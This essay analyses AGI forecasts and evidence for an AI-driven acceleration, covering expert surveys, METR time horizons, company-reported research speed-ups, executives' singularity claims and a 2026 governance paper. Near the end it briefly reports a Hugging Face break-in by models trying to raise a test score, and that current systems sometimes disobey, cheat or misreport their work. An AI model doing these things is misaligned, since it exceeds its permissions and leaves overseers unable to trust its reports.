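The institute surveyed its experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, between April and May 2026. Its definition requires AI to do at least 90 percent of the tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that was superhuman in programming and mathematics but poor at one kind of office work would not meet this definition.

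The 2050 median also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI has arrived. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance and, if it does happen, a 50 percent chance of it happening by 2050. Multiplying these gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050. On the same assumption, the experts gave 75 percent by 2065, which puts the overall median around 2057. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a median of 2047.

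The AI Futures Project makes the opposite kind of exclusion. It explained in August that its dates assume nobody slows development down, so they leave out Chalmers's motivational defeaters almost entirely. Suppose you think there is a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2032 if nobody intervenes, and a 30 percent chance of a ban lasting decades. Under the project's assumption, your median is earlier than 2032. Including the possible ban lowers the chance of AGI by 2032 to 42 percent and moves your median past 2032, although your view of the technology hasn't changed.

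Wording can matter even more than these assumptions. In the AI Impacts survey, the median date for automating every occupation was 56 years later than the median date for automating every task, although occupations consist of tasks. The researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts also asks some people for the year by which an event reaches a given probability, and others for the probability of the event by a given year.

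Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 10 percent responded. They answered in December 2024, but the survey was not published until September 2026. It probably underrepresented researchers at leading AI companies, which now publish less. Field and colleagues found that researchers at these companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Only 25 of the 182 people invited to that study took part. Company researchers have seen recent systems up close, but they also have an interest in believing that their work will succeed.

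A median can also hide wide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of experts on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less.

### Forecasts have missed in both directions

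Some forecasts of superintelligence have been too early. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, but later abandoned the forecast. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI surpassing people by 2027. In February 2026 the project judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as it expected, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By August, it put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the expected pace.

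Other forecasters have expected too little progress. In 2016, the median respondent to AI Impacts' survey expected machines that could do every task by 2061. By 2024, the median had moved to 2042. This change in opinion does not show that the new date is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted that AI's time horizon at 80 percent success would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030. If the horizon keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will reach eight hours by early 2027. The institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

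These errors don't cancel out, because they concern different things. The early forecasts often predicted the date of human-level intelligence by extrapolating hardware trends, and Chalmers objected in 2010 that software was the bigger obstacle. The recent underestimates were about progress on measurable tasks, mostly in software. An expert could underestimate that progress and still be right that AI will take decades to master every kind of office work.

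### Remote, or slow once it begins

Superintelligence could also be decades away even if the transition to it has already begun. This would be the case if AI is already speeding up research but limits on chips stretch the transition over thirty years. The period view is compatible with a slow transition, provided that change is still much faster than before.

One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that people take an "all or nothing view" of AI improving itself, as if somebody would suddenly get it working. The researcher thought the change was "much more gradual" and already happening.

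The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also expect great changes before their median date for AGI. On average, they gave a 70 percent chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did. That includes a 24 percent chance that it will be comparable to farming and an 11 percent chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans.

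## How to tell whether such a period has begun

If AI is already speeding up its own development and the change is gradual, nobody will be able to name the day the fast period began. Historians can date the industrial revolution only roughly, even with hindsight. Anyone trying to tell whether such a period has started must first decide what would count as a start.

Researchers haven't agreed on how to tell whether an intelligence explosion has begun. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn governments about an explosion but acknowledge in a note that defining one precisely is "tricky" and left for future work. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers that defined an explosion as AI automating most research and making technological progress more than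 ten times as fast within five years. Of the respondents, 53 percent gave this at least an even chance. But a tenfold speed-up would be a late sign, because twofold and fivefold speed-ups would come first.

The table gives four tests that could detect a fast period earlier. The thresholds are judgement calls.

| Test | Threshold | What passing would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
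| Capability | AI systems improve about twice as fast as before, for at least two years. | The faster progress has lasted. | Whether AI caused it |
| Research speed | AI makes AI research at least twice as fast, for at least a year. | AI is speeding up its own development. | Whether the loop can sustain itself |
| Generation time | The time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build falls by half. | Each round takes less time. | Whether each round still brings as much improvement |
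| Output | World output doubles within four years. | The change has reached the whole economy. | What caused it, and when AI itself began to speed up |

The tests require a change to last because a single good model can look like an acceleration. Suppose the best AI score has been rising by 15 points a year, and a company releases a model 6 points above that trend. If progress then continues at the old pace, the score rises 21 points in the first year, which looks 40 percent faster. Over three years it rises 51 points instead of 45, which is only 13 percent faster.

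### Capability since 2024

AI has nearly passed the capability test. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch's later data, up to September 2026, show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate nearly doubled and stayed near that level for more than two years, but it didn't keep rising.

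Automated AI research can't explain the acceleration in 2024. Even in January 2025, AI wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. People had found a better method, and progress became faster and then held steady at the new rate.

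The size of the change is also uncertain because the old pace of 8 points depends partly on estimates for models from before 2023, which Epoch AI warns are rough. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

METR's time horizon has grown faster still. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained*, in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, that it rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That is seven and a half doublings in about two years, or one every three months. Chan and colleagues put the earlier doubling time at roughly seven months. Epoch found that growth in the same measure sped up much less, by 40 percent in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time only to five months. The estimate depends on which models and dates an analyst compares.

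The newest time horizons can't show whether such a period has begun, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR fits a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. To estimate that length well, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the set has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. Once a model can do most of those, a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move the estimate by many hours.

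Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI later suggested another measure of pace, the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it had to guess among ten equally likely ones. This measure avoids the problem of running out of hard tasks. But a base model has had only the first stage of training, so the measure would miss most of what reinforcement learning adds, which seems to have produced much of the acceleration since 2024.

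### Research speed inside the companies

The most direct evidence for applying the research-speed test comes from AI companies, mostly reporting on themselves. All the figures in this table are self-reported.

| What the company measured | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote | Anthropic | From a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Share of research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August |
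| AI's success on research tasks that take people 2–4 hours | OpenAI | From 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October |
| AI's success on research tasks that take people 4–8 hours | OpenAI | From 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October |
| Speed-up of a piece of training code | Anthropic | 52-fold by Claude Mythos Preview, about 4-fold by a skilled person |

Anthropic's figure rose strikingly in five months, to 26 percent, though the company used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also measures AI's share of the work, not a gain in speed. If AI did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

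When Anthropic published the 26 percent figure, it estimated that its own acceleration was less than a doubling. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report published with the model) put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. Infobae reports that the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's November estimate of 1.9 was higher mainly because METR could include newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

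To apply the test, we need only the part that AI caused, which METR put at about 80 percent of the increase.

| Total speed-up | Speed-up due to AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 |

On METR's central figures, AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, so the company narrowly fails the test, though a doubling is well within the range of uncertainty. Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

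The case depends on models that outsiders can't test. Zvi accepts that, judging only by the models Anthropic has released, one can argue that there was a single step up with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. Future releases should make it clear whether there was a single step or a lasting increase in pace. In the earlier example, the best model after two years is 6 points above the old trend if there was a single step, and 30 points above it if the pace doubled.

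METR also had reason to be careful with what companies report. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey it relied on was small and badly framed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time of the November report, and a finding of rapid progress could help the sale.

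Answers from OpenAI's staff imply a smaller gain from AI than Anthropic's staff reported. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people is as good as a full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Someone who was 12 times as productive with AI, as Anthropic's staff reported, should be willing to give up 92 percent of the team. The two companies use different models and the question was hypothetical, but the gap is another reason to distrust the higher figure.

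OpenAI's task records also show that the help is uneven. Agents working alone succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35 percent of those that involved launching one.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records like these to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He is right that benchmarks exaggerate. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded just under half the time on two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas models released at the start of the year had already reached about twelve hours on METR's benchmark.

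The evidence for a growing gap is mixed. Naam looks at the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time, which grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. But the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled between March and October, since they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task agents can sometimes complete may be growing faster than the length they can complete reliably.

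### Release dates and generation times

AI companies are releasing new models much more often. In Forbes data cited by Shivam, Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic released its next leading model 186 days later, and needed only 73 days for the one that followed. The average gap between releases in 2026 was about 60 days. OpenAI's gaps fell from more than 400 days to fewer than 100.

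More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because a company can publish the same improvements in smaller pieces. If models improve by 15 points a year, a release 444 days after the previous one brings a gain of 18 points, and a release 60 days after brings 2.5. Companies also choose version numbers partly for marketing.

The gap between releases also differs from the generation time in Ord's theorem, because companies develop several models at once. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. A training run can take three months or more, but a company that starts a three-month run every month will soon be finishing one every month.

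To measure generation time, an outsider would need to know when researchers began using one model and when they began using the successor it helped build, which release dates don't provide. Companies can also improve a finished model several times without repeating the main training run, which could shorten the loop without producing a new version number.

### Output and revenue

World output has recently grown by about 3 percent a year, far below the 19 percent its test requires. Output is also likely to be the last of the four measures to show acceleration, because adoption is slow.

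A moderate rise in growth could also mislead people. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies are investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This spending on data centres adds to output straight away, even if the AI inside them never makes anyone more productive.

The combined revenue of AI companies can grow at an increasing rate even when no single company's growth speeds up, so it may not be a better early sign. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But he points out that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises.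 The table shows this effect for two companies that each grow at a constant rate.

| Year | Company growing 3.5-fold | Company growing 10-fold | Total | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 315 | 100 | 415 | 4.2-fold |
| 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 2,103 | 5.1-fold |
| 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 13,859 | 6.6-fold |

If two companies each grow at a constant rate, but one grows faster than the other, their combined growth rate rises every year even though neither company accelerates. The world economy could speed up in the same way if a fast-growing part of it became large enough, as in Hanson's growth modes. AI companies are still far too small to have this effect.

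The date of the change depends on the test. AI capability began growing faster in 2024. AI's own contribution probably became large at Anthropic after October 2025, though it may still fall short of a doubling. Measured by world output, the fast period hasn't begun.

### Executives who say it has begun

Several heads of technology companies said in 2026 that the Singularity had arrived or was close, but they used the word for different things.

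| Speaker | Date | What he said | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2025 | There is a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". | AI helps people to build better AI. |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity". | The main part of the change is still ahead. |
| Elon Musk | July 2026 | "We are in the Singularity". | He didn't define it. |
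| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | "We're now, like, in the singularity". | A long-expected stage of history has arrived. |

According to Shivam, Altman distinguished a larval version of recursive self-improvement from an AI that updates its own code without any human help in his 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. In the broad sense that includes the larval version, recursive self-improvement has clearly begun.

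His remark a year later was much less precise. In a podcast quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he said that people were now living in "the moment that we used to talk about at the lunch table". ABC News took him to mean that AI had become able to improve itself. If so, this claim was stronger than his 2025 one, and the measurements don't support it. OpenAI's own report from the autumn describes people as still central to its research.

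Hassabis's version is easier to defend. He described the recent progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal, and his foothills metaphor suggests a long climb with no single decisive step. This is close to the view of the singularity as a period, with the present near its beginning. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is sometimes included in the same group, but his claim in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived was about how capable AI is, not how fast it is improving.

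Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been reached. According to Shivam, Russell told Business Insider that only a month earlier, Altman had said AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This is a good objection if "singularity" means that AI has taken over AI research, but a weaker one if it means only that technology is changing unusually fast.

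Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, rejected that weaker meaning. "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," he said. Kurzweil defined the Singularity largely by the speed and depth of technological change, so part of this disagreement is about what the word means.

Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems can't keep learning from experience after training. He compared the Singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller might not notice crossing the horizon. The comparison is apt, because declarations like Altman's and Musk's are hard to judge from the inside. But unlike the traveller, who can't measure the horizon, people inside a fast period could still measure its speed.

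Another critic, the University of Toronto economist Ajay Agrawal, said AI systems "do not want anything" and get their purposes from people. The analyst Brian Jackson said a real singularity would include AI setting its own goals. Good's argument doesn't require that, because a machine that designs better machines on human instructions would still set off the loop.

OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which probably influenced how people heard Altman's words. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, cited the breach as a reason to agree with Altman. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge replied that the models had only been trying to raise their test score, as they had been told to do. Either way, the breach is evidence about whether people can control AI, but not much evidence about how quickly AI is improving.

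In the same month, more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, in case automated research starts to compound faster than institutions can follow. They didn't claim this had already happened.

### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues made a similar but more detailed appeal on 28 September. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper came from a programme at the University of Cambridge. People who run AI research and people who campaign to restrain it rarely sign the same document.

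The paper says that AI now does large parts of AI research, but that the gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion. It adds that newer systems are probably approaching that level. This judgement rests on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the loop. Chan and colleagues also note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misreport their work.

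Their main projection is that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They call this tentative and base it on METR's time horizon. The table shows how much the projected date depends on the horizon's doubling time, starting from a horizon of twelve hours in February 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon in June 2028, in working time |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost 4 years |
| 4 months | 9 months |
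| 5 months | 3.5 months |
| 7 months | 5 weeks |

The projection would therefore hold even if the doubling time became considerably longer than the recent three months. It is less secure if benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do, as Naam argues. A starting point of about three hours in October 2026 is closer to OpenAI's record on its own research, and with a four-month doubling time it would lead to only two and a half weeks by June 2028.

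Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an artificial workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and AI uses roughly 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though they allow for a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that all of this capacity would go to research, leaving none for customers.

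In the last and most dramatic projection, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half once AI does all the research, so a year of today's progress would take five weeks. Chan and colleagues take λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, and β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, from averages of earlier estimates in three areas of AI research. They assume that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months and that nothing else slows progress.

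Their value for λ is 1.4, above its usual maximum of 1. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. The next table lowers λ but keeps the ratio between the two exponents the same, so r is still about 1.4.

| λ | β | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.01 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 37 |

With more ordinary values, the tenfold speed-up takes two or three years instead of one and a half, which would still be very fast. A larger doubt is whether r is above 1 at all, because the credible intervals for two of the three areas include values below 1. The calculation also ignores limits on computing power and data. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the authors consider an explosion far from certain.

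Chan and colleagues ask governments to act in three areas. The first is information. Companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and artificial researchers. Independent auditors might work inside the companies. These measures would supply much of the evidence the tests lack, because companies use their best models internally before anyone else sees them.

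Governments would also develop ways to slow an explosion. They could require safety measures before a company continues, limit how much capabilities may rise in a given time, prepare to pause particular work in data centres, and build tools to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse these powers by holding back every company except a favoured one.

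Finally, they want governments to prepare for the effects, with emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI, better defences against engineered diseases, and safeguards on how officials use AI. They argue that governments must prepare in advance because progress during an explosion would be too fast for normal lawmaking.

A legal limit on how fast AI capabilities may rise would need an agreed measure, and the choice of measure could decide whether a company had broken it. In 2026, a regulator using Epoch's public index would have seen steady progress, while one with access to Anthropic's unreleased models would have seen the pace roughly double.
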